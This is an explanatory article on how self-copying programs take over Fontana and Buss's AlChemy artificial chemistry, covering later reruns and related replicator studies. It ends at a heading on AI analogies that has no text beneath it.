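# Copier takeover in AlChemy, Fontana and Buss's artificial chemistry

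## The AlChemy model: programs that collide in a reactor

AlChemy, short for Algorithmic Chemistry, is a computer simulation in which small programs represent molecules. The simulation picks two programs at random and runs one with the other as its input, and the output is a program that joins the population. Walter Fontana, a theoretical chemist, and Leo Buss, a biologist at Yale, developed the model in the early 1990s to study how organized systems such as living cells arise. It is one of the first artificial chemistries, models that keep a few general features of chemical reactions and leave out the physical detail.

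### The existence problem

Population genetics, the mathematical core of evolutionary theory, describes how the frequencies of gene variants change through mutation, selection and chance. It assumes that genes, organisms and populations already exist, so it does not explain their origin. Fontana and Buss (1994) call this the "existence problem" in *The Arrival of the Fittest*. Their title comes from the botanist Hugo de Vries, who wrote in 1904 that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but "cannot explain the arrival of the fittest". The problem extends beyond the origin of life, because new kinds of individual have appeared several times since. For example, cells with a nucleus arose from combinations of simpler cells.

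Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) ask in *Self Organization in Computation & Chemistry* why biology uses the reactions it does, out of the vast number of alternatives. The usual mathematics does little to answer this. A standard model of a changing system begins with a fixed list of quantities, such as the positions of the planets or the frequencies of some genes, and equations for how they change. Fontana and Buss (1996) point out in *The barrier of objects* that such a model has no place for things whose internal structure causes them to make new things. The list of variables would have to change while the model runs.

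Fontana and Buss therefore looked for a formal system with two properties of chemistry. Molecules combine to make new molecules, and different combinations can give the same product. For example, a chemist can make ethanol from acetaldehyde and sodium borohydride, or from an acetic acid ester and lithium aluminum hydride. The first property supplies novelty, and the second lets reactions link up into networks. Without the second, every reaction would lead to a product that no other reaction makes. They found both properties in the lambda calculus. They acknowledged that they left out other features of chemistry, including space, energy and conservation laws, and they warn against expecting self-replication to be as easy in real chemistry as it is among lambda expressions.

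### A short introduction to the lambda calculus

The lambda calculus is a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s. It can express any computation that a computer can carry out, although it has no built-in numbers or arithmetic. Everything in it is a function that can take other functions as input. A program in this notation is a lambda expression, and it has one of three forms:

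- A variable is a name, such as x.
- An abstraction, λx.E, turns the expression E into a function of x. E is the body of the function, and the λx marks x as a slot for an input.
- An application, (A)B, sets the function A in front of its argument B.

Evaluation consists entirely of substitution. Evaluating (λx.E)B means replacing x with B throughout the body E and deleting the λx. With ordinary arithmetic added for illustration, (λx.x·x + y)10 becomes 10·10 + y. The y doesn't change because no λ refers to it. Such a variable is called free, while one that a λ refers to, like x, is called bound.

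The body of λx.x is a single x, so applying the function to any expression Q replaces that x with Q and gives Q. This is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Applying λx.λy.y to any Q gives λy.y, because the body, λy.y, contains no x to replace and Q is discarded. The choice of letter makes no difference, so λy.y is also the identity function.

The order of application matters. Applying λx.λy.x to the identity function gives λy.λx.x, which is λx.λy.y with its variables renamed and differs from both of the original functions. Applying the identity function to λx.λy.x instead produces a copy of λx.λy.x.

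Letters do cause trouble when the argument contains a free y and the function has a λy of its own. A careless substitution can then bring the free y under that λy and change its meaning. Renaming the function's own y beforehand prevents this. AlChemy also gives all bound variables standard names, in the order in which their λs occur, so that the program can identify copies of the same function.

An expression is in normal form when no further substitution is possible. AlChemy keeps only expressions in this form, which correspond to stable molecules in the chemical analogy. Church and his student J. Barkley Rosser proved that an expression has at most one normal form. Making the leftmost possible substitution at each step will reach the normal form if there is one. The same two expressions in the same order therefore always give the same product.

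Reducing an expression can take many steps. The lambda calculus represents the number 1 as λf.λx.(f)x, a function that applies f once, and the number 2 as λf.λx.(f)(f)x, which applies it twice. Fontana and Buss write out the addition of 3 and 2 in this notation, which takes 54 small steps to reach 5.

Some evaluations never end. The expression λx.(x)x, which applies its input to itself, is in normal form, but applying it to itself gives (λx.(x)x)λx.(x)x, which turns into the same expression at every substitution. Other expressions grow longer at every step. No general procedure can tell in advance which evaluations will stop. This is the lambda calculus version of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will finish. AlChemy therefore stops any evaluation that hasn't finished after a fixed number of steps. This keeps the simulation running, but it also cuts off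 some evaluations that would have finished, which changes the chemistry slightly.

### The reactor, step by step

The reactor is a simulated vessel that holds a population of N expressions. It is well mixed, so any expression can meet any other. An expression may be present in many copies, as a molecule is in a test tube. The standard procedure in the 1994 paper is as follows.

1. **Fill the reactor.** The program generates N = 1,000 random expressions, all different. It builds each one piece by piece, choosing at random between a variable, an abstraction and an application. At a nesting depth of 20 it always chooses a variable, which brings the expression to an end. It then reduces each expression to normal form.
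2. **Draw a pair.** The program picks two expressions at random, A first and B second. The opposite order is equally likely.
3. **Collide them.** The program applies A to B and reduces the result to normal form. This is the collision A∘B. The reduction may take at most 10,000 steps and may fill at most 4,000 characters at any point, and the finished product may not exceed 1,000 characters.
4. **Check the result.** If the reduction runs over a limit, or the collision breaks one of the rules in force, the collision is elastic: the program discards any product, leaves the population as it was and draws a new pair.
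5. **Make room and add the product.** Otherwise the collision is reactive. The program removes one expression at random from the N in the reactor and adds the product. Both A and B stay, unless the random removal happens to fall on one of them.
6. **Repeat** from the second step.

The limits are settings, not part of the theory. For example, *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (Vimal, Mathis and colleagues, 2025) sets the step limit at 8,000 and measures size by counting the nodes in an expression's syntax tree.

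In all the 1994 experiments, an expression could act on another only if it began with λ. An expression that does not, such as (y)B with a free y, has no slot for an input. Applying it to C gives ((y)B)C, a longer string that allows no substitution at the front and that no other collision could have produced. Its further products would be of the same kind. If the program allowed them, they would accumulate and eventually prevent any network in which different reactions lead to the same product.

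The rule matters only where free variables occur, because a normal form without them always begins with λ. Mathis and colleagues found that if they left free variables in the starting expressions, a function that ignores its input and returns a fixed symbol usually came to dominate. They inferred that Fontana and Buss had bound every free variable at the start, which the original code can do by adding λs to the front of an expression. That is probably true of most of the runs but perhaps not all, since Fontana and Buss remark that the basic expressions from which their lasting networks grew usually but not always lacked free variables.

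Keeping both A and B after a collision is a bigger departure from chemistry, where reactions normally use up their ingredients. Fontana and Buss admit in their 1996 essay that it does "obvious violence to the chemical metaphor". They kept both because every expression starts out as a single copy, and a reaction that used up its ingredients could destroy the only copy of an expression the system needed later. They could have started with many copies of each, but they had no way to know how many would be enough, and the number they chose might have affected which networks could form.

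### The rate equation

For a large reactor, an equation gives the average course of events. In the simple case where all collisions react, it reads:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Σₖ a(j,k→i) xⱼ xₖ − xᵢ

Here i, j and k are types of expression, and xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, so the shares add up to 1. The coefficient a(j,k→i) is 1 if j∘k gives i, and 0 if it gives anything else. The double sum runs over all ordered pairs of types. Time t is in units of N reactive collisions, where N is 1,000 at the standard setting.

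Both terms follow from the procedure. The chance that the next collision is of j on k is xⱼxₖ, so the double sum is the chance that the next product is of type i. The chance that the next removal takes an expression of type i is xᵢ. The expected change in the number of copies of i is the first chance minus the second. Dividing by N gives the expected change in its share, and the N cancels when the unit of time is N collisions. If some collisions are elastic, they remove nothing, so the last term becomes xᵢ times the fraction of collisions that react, and the unit of time becomes N collisions of any kind.

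If no collision produces type i, only the last term is left, and the share of i shrinks exponentially, to about 37 percent of its starting value after one unit of time and to less than 1 percent after five. Some of the 1994 runs lasted around 500,000 collisions, far too long for an expression to remain by luck without being produced.

In a reactor that holds only the identity function and λx.λy.y, four collisions are possible. Only the identity function acting on λx.λy.y produces λx.λy.y; the other three produce the identity function. If f is the share of λx.λy.y, the equation becomes df/dt = (1 − f)f − f = −f². Starting from one half, f falls to a third after one unit of time and to a tenth after eight. Production slows the decline of λx.λy.y but does not match the rate of removal.

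Fontana and Buss call the equation an imperfect model of the reactor. It requires a complete list of types at the start, but the reactor keeps making new ones. The equation also treats each type's share of the population as a continuous quantity. In a population of 1,000, a rare type may have only one copy, and randomly removing that copy eliminates the type even if the equation predicts that it will persist.

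### No goal in the program

Many methods for evolving programs rely on what Vimal and colleagues describe as an external fitness function, a measure that the experimenter writes to decide which candidates go on to the next round. AlChemy has no such function, and it removes expressions regardless of what they do. The reactor's fixed size still creates a kind of selection pressure. Every new product displaces an existing expression, so frequently produced types gain ground on rarely produced ones.

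Fontana (2019), in *From computation to life*, a lecture at the Collège de France, reduces the model to two laws, "making" and "forgetting". Because of forgetting, an expression h can last only if some pair, f and g, keeps producing it. But f and g are also subject to removal, so other collisions must keep producing them, and so on. This chain can continue indefinitely only if it leads back to expressions already in it. A large network of expressions that make one another meets this condition, as does a single expression that copies itself. In the reactor's plain form, copiers usually took over.

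## 1990 to 1994: copiers take over, and copying is banned

Fontana first compared reactors with and without copying in 1990, in an earlier version of AlChemy. Its programs were written in a stripped-down form of the programming language LISP, with six built-in operations on trees of symbols. In the working paper *Algorithmic Chemistry*, Fontana concluded that the kind of organization that emerges depends completely on whether self-replicators are available.

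*Functional Self-organization in Complex Systems* (Fontana, 1990) briefly describes the runs, most of which started from 1,000 random functions. With copying allowed, collisions produced new functions less and less often. Some of the surviving functions copied only themselves, some copied everything they met, and some copied only certain partners. The survivors could support one another for a very long time, and one run still had a stable network of cooperating functions after 300,000 collisions. Fontana expected chance to drive such a population eventually into one of a few final states: a single replicator, a mixture of functions that no longer reacted, or a self-maintaining set that any one of its members could rebuild. The paper does not include how often each occurred.

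When Fontana forbade copy reactions, the surviving functions were structured like polymers, which are chains of repeated units. They built one another up and broke one another down, and new ones kept appearing. In one example, two families could not survive apart, yet a single unit of each was enough to regenerate the whole system. When Fontana injected new random functions, populations without copying moved to new and more diverse states, while those with copying eventually lost much of their structure.

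### Level 0: the unrestricted reactor

Fontana and Buss made the same comparison in the lambda calculus for their 1994 paper. A typical run began with random expressions and no ban on copying. At first, collisions often produced expressions new to the reactor, but later they produced only expressions already present. Every surviving expression took part in a copy action, a collision whose product is identical to one of the two expressions that collided. In symbols, for every surviving f there was a surviving g such that g∘f = f or f∘g = f.

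Fontana and Buss call this outcome Level 0. "In many instances" only one type of expression was left, a self-copier, for which f∘f = f. Other runs ended with a small group of expressions that copied one another. The paper shows that these outcomes and the higher levels described below can happen, but it doesn't report how many runs produced each.

Most of the groups were hypercycles, a structure that the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster had studied in the 1970s as a possible stage in the origin of life. In a hypercycle, the first member copies the second, the second copies the third, and so on until the last copies the first.

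These rings were fragile and typically collapsed to a single replicator when Fontana and Buss added a few random expressions. They attribute most of these collapses to parasites, new expressions that members of the ring copy but that don't copy any member in return. A ring also cannot repair itself. If chance removes the last copy of a member, its neighbor has nothing left to copy, and no other collision makes the missing expression. The reactor's lack of spatial structure makes rings more vulnerable, since other researchers had found that hypercycles can resist parasites when the molecules are spread over a surface.

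### The replicator equation

If every collision is a copy action, the rate equation for the reactor takes a simpler form. The collision j∘k must then give either j or k, so the only collisions that produce type i are those in which i takes part. Let b(i,j) be the number of the two collisions i∘j and j∘i that give i, which can be 0, 1 or 2. For i colliding with its own type there is only one case, i∘i = i, so b(i,i) is 1. The equation becomes:

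dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Σⱼ b(i,j) xⱼ − 1)

This is a case of the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competition between genes or species, and game theorists between strategies. The sum is the rate at which each copy of i gives rise to further copies. The 1 is the population average of that rate, as long as all collisions react. Types with a higher rate than average spread, and the others decline.

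Because xᵢ multiplies everything on the right, a type whose share starts at zero stays at zero. The equation can describe which existing types will win, but no new type can arise in it. Fontana and Buss therefore regard the standard mathematics of evolution as the special case of their own in which objects only copy.

### A worked example of takeover

The pair of expressions that illustrated the rate equation also shows how a copier takes over. The example is not one of the published experiments. Let I be the identity function and let E be λx.λy.y. Their four collisions are:

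| Collision | Product | Copy action? |
|---|---|---|
| I∘I | I | Yes |
| I∘E | E | Yes |
| E∘I | I | Yes |
| E∘E | I | No |

The identity function copies whatever expression it acts on, so it copies E just as it copies itself. Its share of the population can grow only if other expressions produce it, and E always does, regardless of what it acts on.

Suppose I has share x. The collisions I∘I and E∘I produce it with a combined chance of x² + x(1 − x), which equals x and balances its rate of removal. Its net gain therefore comes only from E∘E, so dx/dt = (1 − x)², and the gain shrinks as E becomes rare. After the first 8 units of time, or 8,000 collisions among 1,000 expressions, E declines very slowly. According to the equation, E takes almost 1,000 units to fall to a single copy, although in the simulation chance would probably remove the last copies much sooner.

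One of the small groups that Fontana and Buss present as typical behaves in the same way. It has two members, here called G and H:

- G = λx.(x)λy.λz.(z)y
- H = λx.(x)λy.λz.(z)λu.λv.(v)u

Reducing the four collisions of G and H gives the table above, with G in place of I and H in place of E. Fontana and Buss describe such groups as stable, but by the rate equation H should slowly disappear, leaving only G. G copies itself and H, but it is not an identity function in general, since it turns λx.λy.(x)λz.x into something else. The same expression can therefore be a copier in one population and build new expressions in another.

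### The copy ban

Fontana and Buss next changed one rule to ban copying. If a collision's product is identical to either of the two expressions that collided, the collision is elastic, so the population does not change. This copy ban does not remove any expressions, so the reactor may still contain identity functions. They can no longer add anything to the population when they act on other expressions, because they only return copies.

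For I and E, the ban allows only the reaction E∘E = I. Nothing produces E any more, and each reactive collision adds a copy of I and removes an expression at random. Most collisions are now elastic, so E declines more slowly than before, and its share takes 48 units of time to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Once fewer than two copies of E remain, no further reaction is possible. For the ban to produce organization, the reactor must contain expressions that can produce one another without copying.

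### The simplest Level 1 organization

Two expressions that can do this are K = λx.λy.x and L = λx.λy.λz.y. Applying K to K replaces x with K and gives λy.K, which is L once the variables have their standard names. Applying L to L discards the input, because the body of L does not contain x, and leaves λy.λz.y, which is K. So K∘K = L and L∘L = K, and the reactor regenerates both expressions although neither copies itself.

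K and L belong to the simplest organization that Fontana and Buss observed under the ban. Each of its members consists of a row of λs followed by a single variable. If A(i,j) is the expression with i λs that ends in the jth variable, K is A(2,1) and L is A(3,2). Two laws describe the collisions:

- **When j is greater than 1:** A(i,j)∘A(k,l) = A(i−1, j−1). The expression ignores its input and loses its first λ.
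- **When j is 1 and i is greater than 1:** A(i,1)∘A(k,l) = A(k+i−1, l+i−1). The expression returns its input with i − 1 more λs in front.

The first law makes expressions shorter and the second makes them longer. For example, K∘L gives A(4,3), which is longer than either K or L, and A(4,3)∘K gives L again. The laws also predict L∘K = K, but the ban discards this reaction because it copies K.

Someone who knew nothing about the lambda calculus could discover these laws by watching the reactor, and could then predict the product of any collision. In Fontana and Buss's definition, the members of an organization share a grammar, act on one another according to a fixed set of laws, and include a subset that keeps itself going. The set of possible members is infinite here, and a reactor with 1,000 places holds only a small part of it. Rare members keep disappearing and reappearing, but the grammar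 and laws stay the same.

This is also why the organization can repair itself. The difference between i and j stays the same along a chain of products, so the members fall into families. K and L are the smallest members of the family in which the difference is 1. Any one type can rebuild its whole family. If only copies of L were left, L∘L would produce K, and K would then produce the longer members. In a reactor with several families, none has an advantage over the others, and chance eventually eliminates all but one. After that, the remaining types can replace any type that is lost.

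Fontana and Buss tested the resilience of their Level 1 organizations by adding random expressions, typically ten copies each of three types. The new expressions usually disappeared, but sometimes they became a lasting extension of the organization. These small disturbances never destroyed an organization, though larger ones could. Some organizations also drifted slowly toward an inert state.

To find other organizations, Fontana and Buss reran the reactor with a filter that discarded expressions sharing the known organization's grammar. In one result, the expressions behaved like numbers and their collisions computed differences. Another result took 20 equations to describe. Both the filtering and the copy ban therefore contributed to the variety in the paper.

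### Weaker limits on copying

Once an organization had formed, Fontana and Buss could usually allow copying again without disrupting it. They conclude that copiers have the advantage only at the start, because they take over the reactor faster than a self-maintaining network can form. The members of an established network produce one another fast enough to persist when copying returns.

If the outcome depends on a race, slowing the copiers down should be enough to let organizations develop. Fontana and Buss tried accepting the product of a copy action only some of the time. An acceptance probability of 0.75 was typically low enough for organizations to develop. They also started some runs with more complicated expressions, which are less likely to copy everything they meet. Copiers still took over in some of these runs, but starting expressions that led to organizations were not difficult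 to find.

Parasites provided another route in one experiment, where the expression R = λx.λy.(x)y copied any expression that began with λ. One of these was a parasite that acted on R to produce an expression that didn't begin with λ. When R acted on that product, it made a new, longer parasite, and the cycle repeated. The parasites took up room in the reactor, so copies of R met one another less often. The pattern persisted as its members changed, until they reached the limit of 1,000 characters and the system began to die out.

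### Level 2: organizations that coexist

A Level 2 organization consists of two or more Level 1 organizations and the "glue", Fontana and Buss's term for the expressions that arise from their interaction. In their first example, they grew two organizations separately under the copy ban, one with 54 types of expression and the other with 41. They then put both populations, each with 1,000 expressions, into a reactor with room for 3,000. The larger organization grew much faster at first, but glue soon formed, and both organizations persisted while the amount of glue stayed almost constant. The glue contained building blocks from both organizations and could not maintain itself alone.

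The experimenters had helped produce this result by giving collisions that involved glue a special rule, which transformed both expressions with two randomly chosen functions before applying one to the other. In a second example, two organizations and their glue arose spontaneously in one reactor under the ordinary collision rule with copying banned. One of the organizations disappeared several times, and each time the other organization and the glue rebuilt it. After about 380,000 collisions, it disappeared permanently, along with the glue. Fontana and Buss acknowledge that the conditions for lasting coexistence are strict.

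### The analogy with the history of life

The same year, Fontana and Buss argued in *What would be conserved if 'the tape were played twice'?* that all three levels are generic to this kind of abstract chemistry. The title refers to a thought experiment by the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked whether evolution would take the same course if it started over. They expected hypercycles to reappear, self-maintaining organizations to follow if something inhibited replication, and these organizations to be able to combine. Mathis and colleagues later qualified that conclusion after rerunning the original code.

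Fontana and Buss compare the three levels to stages in the history of life. Level 0 corresponds to self-replicating molecules, Level 1 to simple cells without a nucleus, and Level 2 to the more complex cells that arose when simple ones combined. They point out that the comparison is imperfect, because real cells reproduce while a Level 1 organization only maintains itself. The reactor never contains several copies of an organization that could compete, so natural selection cannot explain how the higher levels arose. This is a large part of why the result interests Fontana and Buss.

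Schuster objected that a ban on copying might have no counterpart in biology. How strong this objection is depends on how life began. Some researchers think self-maintaining chemistry came before replication, so early chemistry would have had no copiers to ban. Others think replicating molecules came first, which would make the experiments with slower copying or with parasites more relevant. Fontana and Buss conclude that both orders are possible in principle, and that their model cannot show which is more likely.

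Their warning about self-replication applies to this analogy too. By 1990 chemists had made a few molecules that replicate, but designing one appeared far harder than writing a lambda expression that copies, such as the identity function, which needs only one λ and one variable.

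## 1996 to 2025: new versions and a rerun of the original code

Fontana and Buss meant the first AlChemy to be as simple as possible. In their 1996 essay, Fontana and Buss list five ways in which it departs from real chemistry:

- Molecules react only with certain partners, but any function can act on any expression.
- A chemical reaction has no first and second partner, but A∘B and B∘A usually give different products.
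- Reactions use up their ingredients and conserve atoms. AlChemy keeps both colliding expressions, and a function whose variable occurs twice in its body duplicates its input from nothing.
- Some reactions yield several products, but a collision yields one at most.
- Reactions differ in speed, but all collisions count the same.

Fontana and Buss's first remedy was to give every expression a type, which specifies what inputs a function accepts and what outputs it returns. Programming languages use types to reject mistakes, such as trying to remove the blanks from a list of numbers. In the typed reactor, a collision is elastic if the types don't match. They built this version and found that organizations still formed, but with considerably more difficulty. Mathis and colleagues later proved that a typed version can reproduce any sequence of reactions in any chemical network, though the proof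 does not show that random collisions are likely to follow that sequence.

The second remedy was to replace the lambda calculus with linear logic, in which a proof uses up its assumptions. A molecule would be a proof, and a reaction would join two proofs that fit together. Fontana and Buss expected this to give symmetric reactions, conservation of matter and several products at once, but they had not yet implemented it.

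They added that an expression which copies some partners and builds new expressions from others hinders hypercycles and favors Level 1 organizations.

### Combinatory Chemistry

In *Combinatory Chemistry* (2020), Germán Kruszewski and Tomas Mikolov found a simpler way to conserve matter. They objected that AlChemy reached each level of organization only after an outside intervention, such as the copy ban, and that randomly removing expressions can disturb the system in arbitrary ways.

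Their system uses combinatory logic, a relative of the lambda calculus that has no variables. Every expression consists of three building blocks, S, K and I. The block I is the identity function, and K is the function λx.λy.x. There are three main reactions:

- (I f) turns into f and releases I.
- (K f g) turns into f and releases g and K.
- (S f g x) turns into f x (g x) and releases S. Since x now occurs twice, the reaction takes the second x from the surroundings and cannot happen without it.

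The number of S, K and I blocks therefore never changes. Expressions can also join or split at random, but at much lower rates.

Under these rules the identity function, I, cannot copy. If I joins an expression f and the pair reacts, the result is one I and one f, the same as before they joined. In AlChemy the same collision leaves the original f in the reactor and adds another.

The reactor starts with single blocks only. The 2020 version also supplied emerging structures with the ingredients they needed. Kruszewski and Mikolov stopped supplying these ingredients in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021), which describes a run with a million blocks. The variety of expressions rose sharply, then declined as several self-maintaining structures appeared. One was SII(SII), which takes in a copy of SII, breaks it down into single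 blocks and returns to its original form. It corresponds to λx.(x)x applied to itself, which AlChemy cuts off because the evaluation never ends.

Another structure did reproduce. In each cycle it took in three copies of an ingredient made of six blocks, used two to build a second copy of itself and broke down the third. The ingredient was scarce, and the structure died out at about time 200 in a run of 1,000 time units. It returned at about time 400 for two cycles of reproduction. A self-copier arose without any ban on copying, and a shortage of material kept it from taking over. Kruszewski and Mikolov speculate that in larger systems such a population would recover from shortages.

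### Rerunning the original code

Mathis and colleagues reran the original AlChemy program to find out how often each outcome occurs, which the 1994 paper had not reported. The program was still available online and needed only small changes to run on a modern computer.

They first did 1,000 runs with copying allowed. Each run started with 1,000 different random expressions and lasted six million collisions. The program added 100 new random expressions after every million collisions, five times in all. Many runs ended with only a few types of expression, as the 1994 results would suggest. Others kept tens or hundreds. One run settled at about 380 types, and the added expressions did not disturb it. Individual expressions in such populations kept changing, but each population had its own typical diversity and average expression length.

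Mathis and colleagues conclude that copiers are unlikely to dominate in general, but they do not state what share of the runs ended with only the identity function. That share cannot be inferred from the number of types left, because a population with few types may still be a Level 1 organization. For example, one run with copying banned ended with four types that produced one another through 12 reactions. The unrestricted runs do show that diverse organizations can form and last without any limit on copying. In 1994, Fontana and Buss had usually obtained such organizations by banning copying or slowing it down.

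Copiers may never have appeared in the diverse runs. To test this, Mathis and colleagues replaced a set percentage of the expressions in the final populations of 50 runs with the identity function. They tried four percentages on each population and continued each run for another million collisions.

Replacing 50 percent of the expressions did not cause collapse. (The sentence in the paper lacks the word "not", but the rest of the passage makes sense only with it.) Replacing 90 percent destroyed some but not most of the populations. At 99.9 percent, which left a single other expression, the populations collapsed, but only after a relatively long time.

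A population counted as surviving this test as long as the reactor still contained anything other than the identity function. After a large replacement, the surviving population often had little in common with the original one. The test is therefore good evidence that the identity function has trouble taking over, but much weaker evidence that a particular organization can withstand it.

### Why the identity function loses ground

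Mathis and colleagues trace this robustness partly to the order of application. The identity function returns whatever it acts on, but when another expression acts on the identity function, the result may be neither of the two. It also helps that both colliding expressions stay in the reactor.

The rate equation can illustrate the effect, although this calculation is not part of their paper. Suppose that all collisions react and that no other expression ever produces the identity function. If its share of the population is x, only collisions between two identity functions produce it, and these have a chance of x². The equation becomes:

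dx/dt = x² − x

This is negative for any share between 0 and 1. A share of 0.5 falls to 0.27 after one unit of time and to less than 0.01 after five. A share of 0.9 falls to 0.5 in just over two units. The identity function copies everything it acts on, so most of its collisions with other expressions help those expressions persist.

In the earlier example of I and E, the identity function won because E produced it in every collision. Real populations can lie between these two cases. Let q be the fraction of collisions that produce the identity function when some other expression acts first. Then:

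dx/dt = (1 − x)(q − x)

If q stays constant, the identity function's share of the population moves toward q. With q at 0.1, it settles at a tenth. The function takes over completely only if nearly all of these collisions produce it.

The simpler equation fails for the runs with 99.9 percent replacement. If q were zero, the single remaining expression would disappear by chance about half the time and multiply otherwise. The collapse of these populations suggests that the remaining expression and its products often made the identity function.

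In 1996, Fontana and Buss listed ways in which AlChemy differs from real chemistry, including that the result of a collision depends on the order of the two expressions and that both expressions survive it. A more realistic version of AlChemy might therefore lose some of this protection against copiers.

### How much depends on the starting expressions

When the original generator binds free variables, it puts all the new λs at the front of the expression, which tends to produce functions with many inputs.

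Mathis and colleagues compared this generator with one that draws a random branching tree and then fills in the variables. It binds a free variable by inserting a λ directly above that variable in the tree. This turns the variable into λx.x, the identity function, so the starting expressions can already contain identity functions.

They tested both generators under the copy ban. For each one they made five starting populations and ran each population with five different sequences of random choices. The original generator led to a variety of lasting organizations. With the new generator, the reactor quickly filled with the identity function.

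Copying cannot explain this takeover, because the ban was in force. Other expressions kept producing the identity function when they collided with one another. It was almost inert, since at least half of its collisions were elastic, so it accumulated as an end product, much as the function I did in the example of I and E under the ban. A reactor full of identity functions therefore does not prove that copying caused the takeover. Mathis and colleagues suspect that the treatment of free variables is the main reason for the difference between the generators, but they did not test it separately.

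The new generator cannot explain why the unrestricted runs of 2024 look more diverse than those of 1994, because both studies used the original generator for these runs. Some settings may have differed. For one run under the ban, Mathis and colleagues give a maximum nesting depth of 7 and a limit of 500 reduction steps, while the standard values in 1994 were 20 and 10,000. A lower step limit makes more collisions elastic, which could affect the outcome in either direction. Fontana and Buss's results with more complicated starting expressions suggest that simpler ones should have helped copiers. The new runs were also longer, which gave copiers more time to take over.

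The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Fontana and Buss wrote that a single self-copier was left "in many instances", and many of the new runs also ended with only a few types. Fontana and Buss gave no frequencies, so their account might have left out a minority of diverse runs. Deciding between these explanations would require unrestricted runs with one setting changed at a time.

### Organizations under the ban

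Mathis and colleagues also tested how stable the organizations are when copying is banned. In one test they replaced ten expressions with random ones. In another they changed only the sequence of random choices. They continued each run for 100,000 collisions and compared the resulting set of expressions with that of an unmodified run.

Some organizations returned to nearly the same set after either change, while others drifted away. One of them often turned into a different organization, sometimes sharing no expressions with the unmodified run, but it was also changing without being disturbed. Fontana and Buss had reported that small disturbances never destroyed an organization.

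The two findings may be compatible, because the comparison counts shared expressions and ignores the laws that govern them. In the simplest Level 1 organization, rare members come and go while the grammar and laws stay the same, and the comparison would record this as change.

For Level 2, Mathis and colleagues combined pairs of organizations that had developed separately. They put both populations, about 1,000 expressions each, into a reactor with room for 2,500 and ran it for a million collisions. The outcomes for 455 pairs were:

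| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Mutual destruction: the result resembles neither organization | About 68% |
| Domination: one organization replaces the other | About 27% |
| Coexistence: the result resembles both | About 5% |

Coexistence required an average similarity of more than 0.1 to both originals, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Few pairs met even this low threshold. However, the measure again does not account for laws, so it may have missed organizations that survived with different members. Mathis and colleagues did not look for Level 2 organizations that arise spontaneously in a single reactor, as one did in 1994.

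*First Steps towards Categorical Algebraic Artificial Chemistry* (2026) describes the emergence of self-maintaining organizations in AlChemy as reproducible and cites the rerun. That is a fair summary for Level 1, but the rerun gives much less support to the 1994 claim that all three levels are generic.

### Steering the reactor with selective copiers

Vimal and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the rerun, used copying to steer AlChemy toward useful programs. They added amplifiers, expressions that test whatever they act on. An amplifier returns the tested expression if it passes and returns the amplifier itself if it fails.

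The lambda calculus can express this choice directly because it represents "true" as a function that returns the first of two inputs and "false" as one that returns the second. An amplifier applies the result of its test to f and itself, in that order, which returns a copy of one of the colliding expressions. The method therefore could not work under the copy ban.

In the first experiment, the target was the successor function, which adds 1 to a number. Vimal and colleagues placed a few copies of it in reactors with 5,000 expressions and ran each for a million collisions. When successor functions made up more than 0.16 percent of the starting population and amplifiers at least 10 percent, successor functions made up more than 20 percent of the final population in half of the runs. They never reached that level without amplifiers.

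They then left out the target and started with S, K and I in equal numbers, along with amplifiers. They replenished the amplifiers every 100,000 collisions because random removal kept reducing their number. The successor function and a function that adds 2 both emerged reliably. They also supplied a fourth building block, P, which turns the successor function into addition, to produce a function that adds any two numbers. In 1,000 runs without P, addition appeared only once and disappeared before an amplifier could copy it. The successor function arose fewer than five times in over 1,000 runs that began instead with random expressions from the tree-based generator.

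The identity function made up more than a quarter of the starting population in the successor experiment, but the problem Vimal and colleagues describe came from "trickster functions", which pass a test without doing the intended computation. For example, if an amplifier checks whether a function gives 5 for the inputs 2 and 3, a function that always returns 5 passes. An amplifier that returns many copies at once can rescue a rare target, but it can also let a trickster dominate the reactor. Vimal and colleagues reduced the problem by adding checks to the tests, such as a requirement that a function use its inputs, but no finite set of tests can rule out every trickster.

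### Replicators from random programs

Copiers can also arise in programming languages very different from AlChemy's. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues adapted Fontana's reactor to 64-byte programs. Their main language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. The simulation joins two of its 131,072 programs end to end, runs them as one and separates them again. While they run, the programs can overwrite themselves and each other.

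All programs were random at the start and no fitness function rewarded replication, but self-replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds of interaction. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 shorter runs of 128 rounds, so replicators were rarely present from the beginning. Turning off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

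One objection is that BFF makes copying easy, since two of its ten instructions copy a byte from one place to another, and comparisons with other languages support this. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump to a different place in the program. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes, while a variant of the language needed only 25. No replicators arose from random programs in either, but they often took over when the researchers put one in by hand, so the difficulty lay in producing the first one.

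In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers at Google separated the appearance of a replicator from its takeover by testing programs in *BFF* directly for self-replication (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs in the ordinary BFF reactor, and after 29 million when they drew programs completely at random. When they made half of the bytes valid instructions, random drawing needed only 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, contrary to what the 2024 study had suggested.

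Knierim and colleagues also restricted copying while the reactor ran. When they blocked it entirely, replicators still appeared in 40 percent of runs within 50 million rounds, though far more slowly than usual. The copy instruction remained part of the language, so this result does not refute the objection that BFF makes copying easy. Milder restrictions, which limited how far programs could build on pieces that earlier interactions had copied, only slightly delayed the first replicator but prevented replicators from taking over.

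A BFF replicator has an advantage over AlChemy's identity function because it writes its own code over the program that follows it, while the identity function adds copies of whatever it acts on. Even so, when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working replicator to a random population, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs. The replicator is the second program of the pair in half of its interactions, and the first program may then destroy it before it copies itself.

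## Copier takeover as an analogy for optimization and AI

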